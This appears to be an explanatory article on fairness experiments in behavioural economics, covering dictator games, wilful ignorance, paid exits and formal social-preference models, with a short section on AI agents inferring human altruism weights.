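# Moral Wiggle Room, Audience Effects and the Modelling of Human Fairness as a Stable Preference

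## What a dictator game measures and what a stable fairness preference predicts

Economists and psychologists study fairness by giving people real money and letting them decide how much to share with a stranger. Many participants share even though they don't have to. In the 1990s, economists began to build models that explain this sharing by assuming that each person cares about other people's income to some degree, and that this degree stays the same across situations. Other experiments made this assumption harder to defend by showing that people share less when they can avoid learning how their choice affects the other person, leave the game quietly, take money as well as give it, or act without being seen.

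*Moral wiggle room* refers to features of a situation that let people act selfishly without clearly appearing selfish to others or to themselves. An *audience effect* is a change in behaviour caused by being watched or believing that one is being watched. Both can affect how well a person's behaviour in one setting predicts their behaviour in another.

### The dictator game

Most of this work starts from the dictator game. One person, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how to divide it with another person, the recipient, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it.

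The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the responder's right to refuse. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder may refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers in that game hand over roughly 40 percent on average, according to *Social Preferences*, a review of the field by Fehr and Charness (2025). They may make generous offers because they are fair-minded or because they fear a refusal. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both games to separate the two motives. When participants played for real money, the two games produced significantly different results, and doubling the amount did not change that. The researchers concluded that fairness alone could not explain the ultimatum offers.

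Most dictators still gave something when the recipient had no veto. In that study, about 20 percent kept everything, about 60 percent gave something but less than half, and about 20 percent gave half. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, later pooled more than a hundred published experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money on average. A little over a third gave nothing, and about one in six split the money equally. Fehr and Charness put typical giving lower, at around 20 percent, probably because Engel's pool includes treatments with needy recipients, who tend to receive more. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, re-ran Engel's analysis and found it robust except for the effect of letting dictators take money.

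Economists read this giving as concern for others because the design rules out the obvious alternative explanations. The players are anonymous strangers who meet once, so the dictator has no reputation to build and no favour to expect in return. The recipient does nothing before or after the dictator's choice. *Direct Tests*, a paper on models of other-regarding preferences, contrasts this with games like the ultimatum game, where a player's choice can depend on guesses about the other side's intentions and next move. Fehr and Charness cite experiments of this general kind in which other-regarding behaviour persisted at stakes of up to $10,000, so sharing is not limited to trivial sums. They also warn that anonymity may remove important parts of real social relations. And a dictator who is anonymous to the recipient may still be visible to the experimenter.

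### Two formulas for caring about someone else

A social preference is a person's ranking of outcomes that depends on what others receive as well as on what the person receives. Economists write such a ranking as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. The simplest one is

U = x + λy

where U is the person's utility, x is the person's own payoff, y is the other person's payoff, and λ (lambda) is the altruism weight. At λ = 0 the person is selfish. At λ = 1 a dollar for the other person counts as much as a dollar for oneself, and below zero the person is willing to pay to do harm.

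The second formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. Their subject is inequity aversion, a dislike of having less, or more, than the other person. For two people it reads

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The term max(y − x, 0) is the number of dollars by which the person is behind, or zero if they are not, and α (alpha) is the penalty for each of those dollars. The last term works the same way for being ahead, with β (beta) as the penalty. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A person with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone poorer. A person with β = 1 would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible.

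Both formulas can be applied to a dictator's choice between A, which pays the dictator 6 and the recipient 1, and B, which pays each of them 5.

| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets | Utility with an altruism weight | Utility with inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6 + λ | 6 − 5β |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 + 5λ | 5 |

A dictator with altruism weight λ prefers B when 5 + 5λ is greater than 6 + λ, that is, when λ exceeds 1/4, because B costs the dictator 1 and gives the recipient 4 more. A dictator with inequity aversion prefers B when 5 is greater than 6 − 5β, that is, when β exceeds 1/5. The parameter α doesn't matter here because the dictator never gets less than the recipient.

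The two thresholds describe the same person. For anyone who is ahead or level, Fehr and Schmidt's formula rearranges to (1 − β)x + βy. Dividing by 1 − β turns it into the first formula with λ = β/(1 − β), so a β of 1/5 gives a λ of 1/4. The formulas differ only when the other person is richer. If the choice is between 5 each and 5 for oneself with 9 for the other, an altruist takes the second option and an inequity-averse person with any α above zero takes the first. Because of this difference, Fehr and Charness hold that simple altruism cannot account for all the evidence. The same population that gives money away in dictator games will also give up money in ultimatum games to deny a greedy proposer the rest.

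Neither formula fits the ordinary dictator game well. Each dollar given costs the dictator a full dollar, so a person with λ below 1 should give nothing and a person with λ above 1 should give everything. Inequity aversion does a little better, predicting an equal split for β above 0.5 and nothing for β below it. Fehr and Schmidt say that the data refute this prediction, since so many dictators give something in between. Their remedy is to let the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the lead, so that a small advantage hardly bothers a person but a large one does.

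The altruism model can explain partial giving if it is curved in a similar way, with each payoff counted by its logarithm, so that U = ln x + λ ln y. The best gift is then a share λ/(1 + λ) of the money, and a dictator who gives 28 percent has an altruism weight λ of about 0.39. But the change also lowers the λ above which a dictator picks B over A, from 0.25 in the linear version to about 0.11, so an altruism weight means little unless one knows which formula it belongs to.

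Fehr and Schmidt also suggested how β might vary across people. In their illustration, 30 percent of the population have β = 0, 30 percent have β = 0.25 and 40 percent have β = 0.6. They chose these values to match ultimatum offers and then checked them against other games, a test they call rather crude. If these values are right, 70 percent of people would choose B over A.

### Why an artificial agent would want the number

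A single weight per person is attractive to anyone who builds machines that work with people. Such a machine needs a partner model, an internal prediction of how the person it deals with will act, but people seldom say how much they care about each other. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer this from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the agent learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour appears to maximise. Under the first formula, someone who picks B over A has a λ above 1/4. An agent that uses the formula can then predict that this person will give up 1 in a quite different setting whenever another person gains 4 or more.

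This inference is less certain than it looks, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A choice of B is compatible with any λ above 1/4, with any β above 1/5, and with a simple liking for even numbers of coins on each side of the table. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the same act may come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate, but argue that agents need to make such inferences to collaborate with people. They model each person's overall reward as the person's own reward plus λ times the average reward of everyone else in the group. With two people and money as the reward, this is the first formula above. For simplicity, they also assume that a person's λ is the same whoever they are dealing with.

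A partner model can also learn directly from behaviour. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), a simulated agent continually updates its estimate of how inclined its partner is to cooperate. Against a partner with a low weight on others' welfare (λ = 0.1), the estimate settled at a negative value, matching the partner's steady refusal to cooperate, and the agent's uncertainty shrank with experience. Better knowledge of the partner raised cooperation only modestly, and the agent's own weight on the partner's welfare mattered far more. Both partners were programs with a fixed λ, and whether humans have one is an empirical question.

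### What a stable preference rules out

A person with a stable fairness preference can still behave differently when the options change. Fehr and Schmidt built their model largely to explain why people who share in two-person bargaining look ruthless in competitive markets. If several responders compete for one proposer's offer, a responder who turns down an insulting split achieves nothing when a rival accepts it. The model does require that the same parameters explain both cases. Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing this by estimating each person's parameters in one experiment, then checking whether they fit the person's choices in another. In a footnote, they concede that a person's inequity aversion is likely to differ between personal matters with a friend and a business deal with a stranger.

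A sharper test keeps the payoffs fixed and changes something the formulas leave out. If a person cares only about outcomes, four predictions follow, which the next four sections test in order.

People should not refuse free information that they would use. Suppose the recipient's payoffs are hidden and the dictator can reveal them at no cost. An informed dictator can pick the best option in every case, while an uninformed one has to settle on a single option for all cases together. Averaged over the possible cases, the informed dictator's utility can never be lower, and it is strictly higher whenever the information would change the choice. In symbols, with s for the unknown state of affairs and a for the option,

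E[maxₐ U(a, s)] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

where E stands for the average over states, weighted by how likely each one is. A wholly selfish dictator has no use for the information and may skip it without contradiction. A dictator who would pick B on seeing the figures in the table has every reason to look.

A stable fairness preference also predicts that no one will pay to escape a choice that they could make selfishly. Suppose a dictator with 10 to divide can instead leave with 9, in which case the recipient gets nothing and never hears of the game. If the dictator stays and keeps all 10, the recipient still gets nothing and the dictator has one more. The altruism formula values these outcomes at 9 for leaving and 10 for staying, and inequity aversion values them at 9(1 − β) and 10(1 − β), so staying is better for every β below 1. Dictators who would like to give something have even less reason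 to leave, because they can stay and give it.

The third prediction is that adding an option changes a dictator's choice only if the dictator prefers the new option. Suppose a dictator who could give anything from 0 to 5 gave 2, and the experimenter then adds the option of taking 1 from the recipient. The amounts attached to the old options are the same, so the dictator still ranks them the same way. The dictator may give 2 again or may prefer to take 1, but will not switch to giving 0, because 0 was available the first time and the dictator chose 2. Choice theorists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

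Finally, a dictator should give the same amount whether the recipient, the experimenter or nobody can connect the gift to the giver, because both formulas contain the payoffs x and y but no term for observers.

Real people make mistakes and change their minds, so an occasional odd choice proves little. But random error gives no reason to expect more selfish choices in one version of a game than in an equivalent one, and the experiments compare such versions. Even if a prediction failed, people might still have some lasting concern for others. Fehr and Charness conclude from the evidence as a whole that a large majority have social preferences of some sort and that purely self-interested people are a minority. Someone with a constant altruism weight and an equally constant wish to look decent, in their own eyes or in other people's, could fail all four tests. An agent that had learned only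 the altruism weight would predict this person badly in situations that added or removed the need to look decent.

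## Choosing not to know what the other person gets

A person who cares only about outcomes should never turn down free information that would change their choice. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let people in a dictator game with two options choose whether to find out what the recipient would get. Many chose not to find out and then acted selfishly, although most people in the same game were generous when they could see what the recipient would get.

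### The hidden-information experiment

In the baseline treatment, dictators saw both players' payoffs and chose between A ($6 for the dictator and $1 for the recipient) and B ($5 each). Seventy-four percent chose B.

In the hidden-information treatment, dictators saw only their own payoffs, which were still $6 for A and $5 for B. A coin flip had already selected one of two payoff tables. One, the conflict game, was identical to the baseline, so the dictator's best option hurt the recipient. The other, the aligned game, swapped the recipient's two payoffs, so the dictator's best option was also best for the recipient.

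| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets in the conflict game | Recipient gets in the aligned game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Dictators knew both tables and the odds, but not which table applied to them. They could find out by clicking a button, which cost nothing, or choose A or B without clicking.

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44 percent did not click, and that 86 percent of those chose A. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, break the original results down by game. In the conflict game, only 37 percent of dictators chose B, half the baseline rate. Everyone who had not looked chose A. Of those who had looked, 75 percent chose B, about the same as in the baseline, so the whole drop came from people who had not looked.

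The samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 16 dictators in each game, so one person's choice changes a percentage by about six points. Some participants may also have made mistakes, since 10 percent of those who looked and found themselves in the aligned game chose B, which left both players worse off.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

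### Why a fixed altruism weight cannot produce this result

Suppose a dictator ranks outcomes by U = x + λy. A dictator who doesn't look has to treat the two tables as equally likely, so the recipient gets $3 on average from either option. Option A is worth 6 + 3λ and option B is worth 5 + 3λ, so A is better by one dollar however altruistic the dictator is. Choosing A in ignorance is therefore not in itself a sign of selfishness, but the decision not to look still needs explaining.

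Now suppose the dictator looks and then acts fairly. In the conflict game they choose B, which is worth 5 + 5λ. In the aligned game they choose A, which is worth 6 + 5λ. The average of the two is 5.5 + 5λ, so the gain from looking is

(5.5 + 5λ) − (6 + 3λ) = 2λ − 0.5

This is positive exactly when λ exceeds 1/4, which is also the weight above which a dictator prefers B in the baseline. The thresholds match because both choices trade the dictator's money for the recipient's at the same rate. Looking and acting fairly costs the dictator 50 cents and gives the recipient $2 more on average, while choosing B in the baseline costs $1 and gives the recipient $4 more. Anyone who accepts one of these trades should therefore accept the other. A dictator with λ between 0 and 1/4 would choose A in both games even after looking, so the information is worth nothing to that person.

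Inequity aversion leads to the same conclusion. Staying ignorant and choosing A is worth 6 − 3β, while looking and acting fairly is worth 5.5 − 0.5β. The gain from looking is therefore 2.5β − 0.5, which is positive when β exceeds 1/5, the same threshold as in the baseline.

If 74 percent of people have a λ above 1/4, at least 74 percent should click the button, leaving at most 26 percent ignorant, and the share choosing B in the conflict game should stay at about 74 percent. In fact 44 percent stayed ignorant, so if the people in the two treatments were alike, at least 18 in every 100 dictators passed up information they would have used.

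A slight dislike of clicking could reconcile fixed preferences with the choice not to look, but only if about half of the people who chose fairly in the baseline had a λ just above 1/4. Nothing else about dictator games suggests such a cluster. At λ = 0.3 the gain from looking is worth 10 cents, which even a slight dislike of clicking could outweigh, but at λ = 1 it is worth $1.50, which is harder to dismiss.

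Spiekermann holds that theories based only on preferences over distributions must be rejected, because a dictator with such preferences would always choose to find out what the other person gets. He adds that people who stay ignorant can be sincere about fairness, since some may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only from those who know that their choice does harm.

### Effort, delay and inaction

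Larson and Capra worried that dictators might stay ignorant to avoid the effort of clicking the button and the slightly longer wait for their money. They also considered omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, because dictators in the original design stayed ignorant by doing nothing.

Their version used folders and cash instead of computers. Each dictator found two folders, one marked for revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other for not revealing them, and could open only one. Each folder contained an envelope for A and another for B, with both players' money inside. The dictator picked an envelope, kept their own share and dropped the rest into a box. Looking and not looking now took the same time and effort, and both required an action.

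The experiment was also double-blind, so neither the recipients nor the experimenters could link a choice to a person. The baseline instructions may have weakened this anonymity, because they had dictators sign a form showing how much they took, under a university ID or Social Security number.

| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose B in the baseline | 74% | 78% |
| Did not reveal | 44% | 53% |
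| Chose B in the conflict game without revealing | 0% | 0% |
| Chose B in the conflict game after revealing | 75% | 40% |
| Chose B in the conflict game, overall | 37% | 22% |

The pattern held, but the test was very small and would be weak evidence on its own. Larson and Capra recruited 54 students, half of them recipients, and split the dictators between two treatments. Their percentages fit 7 fair choices out of 9 in the baseline and 2 out of 9 in the conflict game. For those counts, if hiding the payoffs made no difference, the chance of a drop at least this large is 0.028, which is the value they report. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large differences in the other direction, gives about 0.057.

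Most of the people who looked and found themselves in the conflict game still chose A, unlike in the original experiment. The difference was not statistically significant and, with so few people, could be chance. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators may have felt less guilty because the recipient could not be sure that they had looked. When Larson and Capra asked the recipients to imagine why a dictator would open the folder that hid the payoffs, one answered that "the decision will then be easier."

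### A timer and a second dictator

Dana and colleagues tested two other excuses that left the dictator fully informed. In the plausible-deniability treatment, if the dictator had not chosen by a random moment, a computer picked A or B with equal probability. The recipient saw only the result and could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had decided. Dictators who wanted to choose had ample time to do so.

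*Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) gives the original figures. The computer cut off 7 of the 29 dictators. Of the 22 who chose in time, 12 (55 percent) took A, compared with 26 percent in the baseline. With the computer's picks included, 59 percent of the outcomes were unfair.

Neither formula for caring about others can explain why a dictator would wait for the computer to choose. Dictators can get whichever option they prefer by clicking promptly, while waiting gives them a one-in-two chance of getting the other one. But waiting makes sense for someone who would like the extra dollar and would rather not be the one who took it.

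In the multiple-dictator treatment, two dictators shared one recipient. *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016) explains that either dictator could secure $5 for all three players by choosing B. The dictators got $6 each and the recipient $1 only if both chose A. Dana and colleagues compare this to driving past a stranded motorist in the hope that someone else will stop. More dictators chose A than in the baseline, and van der Weele and colleagues say the wiggle-room treatments overall halved the number of givers.

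This treatment is a weaker test of fixed preferences than the other two because the second dictator also has money at stake. A dictator's choice matters only if the other dictator picks A, and choosing B then costs the other dictator a dollar. Someone who puts the same weight λ on everyone else's payoff compares 6 + 7λ for A with 5 + 10λ for B, so the λ above which they choose B rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

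The change is larger for inequity aversion. In groups of three or more, Fehr and Schmidt average the penalty over the other players, which raises the β needed for a fair choice from 1/5 to 2/5. Under their illustrative distribution of β, the share of fair choices would fall from 70 to 40 percent even if nobody made excuses. The timer and the hidden payoffs avoid this problem because they do not change the number of players or the payoffs.

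Researchers have also asked whether these excuses work outside the dictator game, in situations where the other person has usually done something to respond to. Van der Weele and colleagues added the timer to a trust game, in which a first player could send money, the experimenter tripled it, and a second player then chose whether to return enough to make both equally well off. The timer had no detectable effect on how many second players returned money. It also had no detectable effect in a game where the second player could pay to punish a first player who had taken money. The computer made only 2 of the 256 decisions across both games. The researchers concluded that reciprocity, or answering kindness with kindness and harm with harm, is a more stable disposition than generosity in dictator games.

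Regner reached the opposite conclusion with a trust game closer to the original design. The first player could settle for 2 each or let the second player choose between the familiar options of 5 each, or 6 for themselves and 1 for the first player. Without an excuse, 1 of 16 second players chose selfishly. With the timer, 8 of the 20 who chose in time did, as did 9 of 20 when there was a second trusted player.

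The price of returning a favour may account for some of the disagreement. It was 1 out of 6 in Regner's game and at least 20 out of 50 in the other, and people willing to pay the higher price may have motives strong enough that they do so even when they have an excuse not to. Regner's groups were also small. In an unannounced second round with the roles switched, 3 of 16 chose selfishly without an excuse, which narrows the gap.

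### How common ignorance is, and what changes it

Later experiments leave little doubt that people avoid this kind of information. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu and colleagues (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the hidden-information game. On average, 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had, close to the 44 percent in the original experiment. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the original fall of 37 points.

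Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, review 14 published studies in which the share of participants who chose not to know what the other person would get ranged from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44 percent. Of the 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45 percent) stayed ignorant. The studies took place in university laboratories and on online platforms, with and without time pressure, and some participants stayed ignorant even when it cost them money.

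Incentives explain some of the variation. Grossman and Hua report that more people look when information is cheaper or when fairness costs less, and that fewer people look when they have to hurry.

The default strongly affects how many dictators stay ignorant, even though overriding it takes only one click. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45 percent of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed. The share was 25 percent when they had to click either way, and only 3 percent when they had to click to stay ignorant. The payoffs, and therefore the value of looking (2λ − 0.5), were the same in all three versions.

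This result is hard for more than one theory to explain. If people value ignorance as an excuse, more of them should be willing to click once to get it. One possible explanation is that the click spoils the excuse, because people who have asked not to know can't tell themselves that they were in a hurry or didn't think to find out. Larson and Capra's dictators also had to choose actively, and about half of them still chose ignorance. That fits poorly with Grossman's 25 percent, though Larson and Capra's sample was far smaller.

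Screen layout can matter too. *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025) describes a recent experiment by Grossman, Hua and others in which the rate of ignorance was about 70 percent in a version close to the original, but about 30 percent when participants had to decide about the information before choosing between A and B. However, Grossman and Hua note that Grossman's earlier work found nearly identical rates with one screen and with two. Researchers piloting such studies have also seen large changes after slightly rewording the prompts.

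Some studies found no effect of moral wiggle room. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norwegian samples, donation decisions and settings based on trust. Hua cites an experiment with a different kind of participant and recipient in which only about 10 percent stayed ignorant of what the recipient would get.

Some ignorance isn't deliberate. Grossman and Hua think inattention, limited working memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable portion of it. Someone who clicks straight through to A without noticing the button may care about the recipient as much as anyone and have stable preferences. Inattention would also help explain why defaults and layouts matter so much. A few people avoid looking at the payoffs for generous reasons, to commit themselves to the option that costs them money, but Grossman and Hua describe this as rare and fragile.

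### Excuse or indifference

Selfish people have no use for knowing what the other person gets, so some people don't look because they don't care. This makes it misleading to compare the choices of people who looked with those of people who didn't. The group that didn't look would choose more selfishly even if ignorance had changed nobody's behaviour, because selfish people are more likely not to look.

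Sorting cannot explain a fall in the total number of fair choices, however, and the size of that fall roughly indicates how many people were merely indifferent. In the pooled data from Vu and colleagues, 40 percent stayed ignorant and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points. If people who looked behaved as they would have anyway, and almost everyone who stayed ignorant chose selfishly, about two in five of the ignorant (15.6 out of 40) would have been altruistic had they known, and the rest would have been selfish regardless. The same calculation for the original conflict game gives about three in four, which leaves no visible sorting. Both figures are crude, and those who would have been altruistic include people who weren't paying attention as well as people looking for an excuse.

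*Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models people who avoid information so that they have an excuse to act selfishly. In this self-signalling model, people judge their own character from their actions, much as an outside observer would. They may also care what others conclude, but the model concentrates on self-image because these experiments are anonymous. Someone who knowingly leaves the recipient with $1 has to conclude that they are selfish, while someone who didn't look can go on believing that they would have acted well if they had known.

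A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let

U = x + λy + μp

where p is the probability, judging by what the person did, that they have any altruism at all, and μ (mu) is how much they care about this. Suppose that 20 percent of people have λ = 0, 50 percent have λ = 0.1 and 30 percent have λ = 1, and that μ is 0.8 for everyone.

In the baseline, only the people with λ = 0 choose A, so p is 0 after A and 1 after B. With hidden payoffs, only the people with λ = 1 look, so p is 1 for anyone who looks and then acts fairly. The other 70 percent stay ignorant. Since 50 of those 70 have some altruism, p is 5/7 for them, and self-image is worth 0.8 × 5/7, or about 0.57. The table gives the totals for a person with λ = 0.1.

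| Treatment | What the person does | Money and altruism | Self-image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Chooses A | 6.1 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Baseline | Chooses B | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Hidden payoffs | Doesn't look, chooses A | 6.3 | 0.57 | 6.87 |
| Hidden payoffs | Looks, then acts fairly | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Hidden payoffs | Looks, then chooses A in either game | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.7 |

This person chooses B in the baseline and stays ignorant when the payoffs are hidden. Across the population, the share of fair choices falls from 80 percent in the baseline to 30 percent in the conflict game, although nobody's λ or μ has changed. Anyone who took this person's baseline choice of B as proof of a λ above 1/4 would also be wrong, since the true value is 0.1.

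Ignorance protects a person's self-image only if some unselfish people also choose not to look. If only selfish people did, p would be 0 after not looking. With these numbers, the person in the table stays ignorant only if p is above 0.625.

Two experiments in *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, a 2013 working paper by Grossman and van der Weele, help separate excuse-seeking from indifference. Many participants looked at the recipient's payoffs only after making their choice. Others were willing to pay to stay ignorant.

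Indifferent people should do neither of these things. Someone who is merely curious about the recipient's payoff could just as well look before choosing. The information matters more before the choice, because only then can it create an obligation. Paying for ignorance is even stronger evidence of excuse-seeking. Under a fixed altruism weight λ, the information is worth 2λ − 0.5 or zero, whichever is greater, so nobody should pay to avoid it. Inattention can't explain the payments either, since people have to notice an offer to accept it. The results show that some people seek excuses, but they don't show that most of those who don't look are doing so.

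If ignorance is a better excuse when decent people also use it, then telling people that most others looked should weaken the excuse. Hua tested something close to this by first asking participants to predict how many people in earlier experiments had looked. Some then learned that 10, 30 or 70 percent had stayed ignorant, while a control group received no figure. All participants then played the hidden-information game as dictators, knowing that the recipient would not find out whether they had looked.

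People who learned that most others had looked were more likely to look themselves. The change was largest among those who had expected widespread ignorance and very small among those who had expected little. Hua found little evidence that people who knew in advance they would be the dictator exaggerated how common ignorance was to justify their own. Even people who were told nothing about others stayed ignorant far less often than in earlier experiments, perhaps because being asked to predict what others did made them look. This comparison was exploratory, and differences between Hua's participants and those in the earlier studies could also explain the gap.

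## Paying to leave without being asked

In the hidden-information experiment, dictators could avoid learning how their choice affected the recipient. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, instead let dictators pay one dollar to keep the recipient from learning that there was a choice, and about a third did.

### The nine-dollar exit

The first study had 40 dictators, all students at Carnegie Mellon University who had just finished unrelated surveys. Each divided $10, in whole dollars, with an anonymous person in the same room. The instructions said that the recipient would later get a full explanation of the game, including everything the dictator had read.

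After the dictators had written down a split, but before the recipients heard anything, the experimenters handed the dictators a second sheet offering them $9 in place of the split. If a dictator accepted, the recipient got nothing and never learned there had been a game. Accepting didn't let anyone leave the room sooner.

Eleven of the 40 dictators left. In a second study some months later, 9 of 21 did. The second study also included a private version of the game, in which recipients would never learn about the game, whatever the dictator did. Any gift came with a note that thanked the recipient for their time and called the money an additional payment. Only one of the 24 dictators in this version left.

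| | Dictators | Planned to give something | Left | Left, among those who planned to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 40 | 27 (68%) | 11 (28%) | 9 of 27 |
| Second study, ordinary game | 21 | 16 (76%) | 9 (43%) | 8 of 16 |
| Second study, private game | 24 | 13 (54%) | 1 (4%) | 0 of 13 |

The exits cost recipients much of the money they would have received. In the first study, the planned gifts came to about $96, and recipients got about $66. In the ordinary game of the second study, they got $28 of a planned $56.

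### Why the payoffs can't explain it

A stable fairness preference rules out these exits, since a selfish dictator would rather keep all 10 and a generous one would rather keep 9 and give 1. Even someone with a β above 1, who would throw money away to reduce their lead, would rather split the money 5 each. Someone who cares only about the two payoffs would leave only if they wanted less money for everyone.

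One complication is that the dictators had already committed to a split when they saw the second sheet. Someone who had given away $5 could gain $4 by leaving with $9 instead. Of the 20 people who left the ordinary game, only the three who had planned to keep everything lost money by leaving. A person with a fixed ranking of outcomes still shouldn't leave, since they had already passed over keeping $9 and giving $1, which is better than keeping $9 and giving nothing. But people have second thoughts, and the exit let them take back a generous decision.

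The private game is a good check on this explanation. Dictators had the same chance to take back a gift, but none of the 13 who had planned one did so, compared with 8 of 16 in the ordinary game. The result also counts against three other explanations that Dana and colleagues considered: that dictators wanted to escape responsibility for the recipient, that they preferred not to have a choice, or that they took the exit simply because the experimenter offered it. Each of these reasons should have applied equally in private. The groups were small, but the difference in exits among all dictators, 9 of 21 in the ordinary game and 1 of 24 in the private one, would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01).

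### Not wanting to disappoint someone

Dana and colleagues concluded that many dictators give because they think the recipient expects it. A recipient who has never heard of the game expects nothing and can't be disappointed. The researchers compare leaving to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They express the idea in a formula adapted from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's account of why people tip taxi drivers:

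U = X − m − γ|e − m|

X is the amount to divide, m is the gift, and e is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects. Gamma (γ) is how much each dollar of difference between m and e bothers the dictator.

Suppose a dictator with $10 thinks that the recipient expects $5. If γ is above 1, the dictator would give the $5 and have a utility of 5. Leaving gives a utility of 9, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing, so this dictator leaves. If γ is between 0.2 and 1, the dictator would give nothing but feel bad enough to pay a dollar to leave. That would account for the people who kept everything and then left. If γ is below 0.2, the dictator keeps the $10 and stays.

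As it stands, the formula predicts too many exits. Anyone who gives only to meet expectations should leave, yet 26 of the 43 people who planned a gift in the ordinary game stayed and gave it. Dana and colleagues accept that some people really do care about the recipient. An altruism weight can be added for them:

U = x + λy − γ|e − y|

A dictator who thinks the recipient expects $5 will now give at least that much whenever λ + γ is greater than 1. Suppose one dictator has λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.3, and another has λ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. Both give exactly $5 in the ordinary game, so their choices show only that each dictator's weights add up to more than 1. We need the exit to tell them apart. The first dictator values staying at 9.5 and leaving at 9, and so stays. The second values staying at 6.5 and leaving at 9, and so leaves.

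The same formula predicts smaller gifts in the private game, where there are no expectations to meet. The average planned gift was lower, at $1.79 compared with $2.67, but with so few dictators the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

It is also hard to know what dictators think is expected of them. Some told the experimenters afterwards that a dictator ought to keep all $10 and that other people would expect this. Dana and colleagues suspected that people would agree more about what is fair if the options were those in the hidden-information experiment: $6 for the dictator and $1 for the recipient, or $5 each.

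These results make self-image a somewhat less likely explanation for paying to leave, and concern for other people's opinions a more likely one. In Grossman and van der Weele's model of willful ignorance, people mainly want to think well of themselves. If that were the only reason dictators paid to leave, some should have paid to leave the private game too. But this is an imperfect test, because dictators in both versions had already chosen a split and seen how generous they were.

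### Whether the result holds up

In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) cite two later laboratory studies that, like the original studies of these 61 dictators, found that people pay to leave (Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2007; Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2012). Klinowski, who used a version of the exit game to measure how reluctantly people give, cites an estimate by Cain and others (2014) that half of all sharing in such experiments, mostly dictator games, is reluctant. That is slightly more than the 40 percent (17 of 43) of intending givers who left in the original studies.

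*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives indirect support, since it tested related excuses but not the exit game. It repeated three experiments with undergraduates in 2018 and 2019 as part of a graduate course at the University of Pittsburgh. The hidden-information effect was about as large as in the original study, with 213 usable participants instead of 35.

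The other two results pointed the same way as before but were weaker. The first is that people treat the risk that a donation will come to nothing as a reason to keep money for themselves. In the original study by Exley (2015), people valued a risky donation about 10 percentage points less when the alternative was money for themselves, and in Pittsburgh about 5 points less. The second is that people who stand to gain from taking money persuade themselves that their partner is behaving badly too. Ahumada and colleagues found this for beliefs about the partner, with weaker statistical support than in the original, but not for beliefs about people in general. People therefore do seem to use excuses, but the first published estimate of the effect may be too high, and 28 and 43 percent are only rough estimates of the exit rate.

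### Willing and reluctant sharers

In the exit experiment, dictators learned of the exit only after choosing a split. In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber instead let people decide whether to enter a setting where they could share. Sharing fell significantly when people could stay out. The researchers distinguish willing sharers, who enter and give, from reluctant sharers, who give if they are in the game but would prefer to stay out.

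The experimenters then paid people to enter the sharing game. The total amount shared went up, but those who entered gave less on average, because the payment attracted the people who shared least.

An example with invented numbers shows how both things can happen at once. Suppose 100 people can each take $10 and leave, or play a dictator game with $10. Thirty are willing sharers who give $4. Forty are reluctant sharers who give only because they feel they must. Of these, 20 give $4 and 20 give $1. The last 30 never give anything, and they leave unless they would gain by playing.

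| | Who plays | Players | Total given | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | Everyone | 100 | $220 | $2.20 |
| Anyone can leave | Willing sharers | 30 | $120 | $4.00 |
| Anyone can leave, $2 bonus for playing | Willing sharers, reluctant sharers who give $1, people who give nothing | 80 | $140 | $1.75 |

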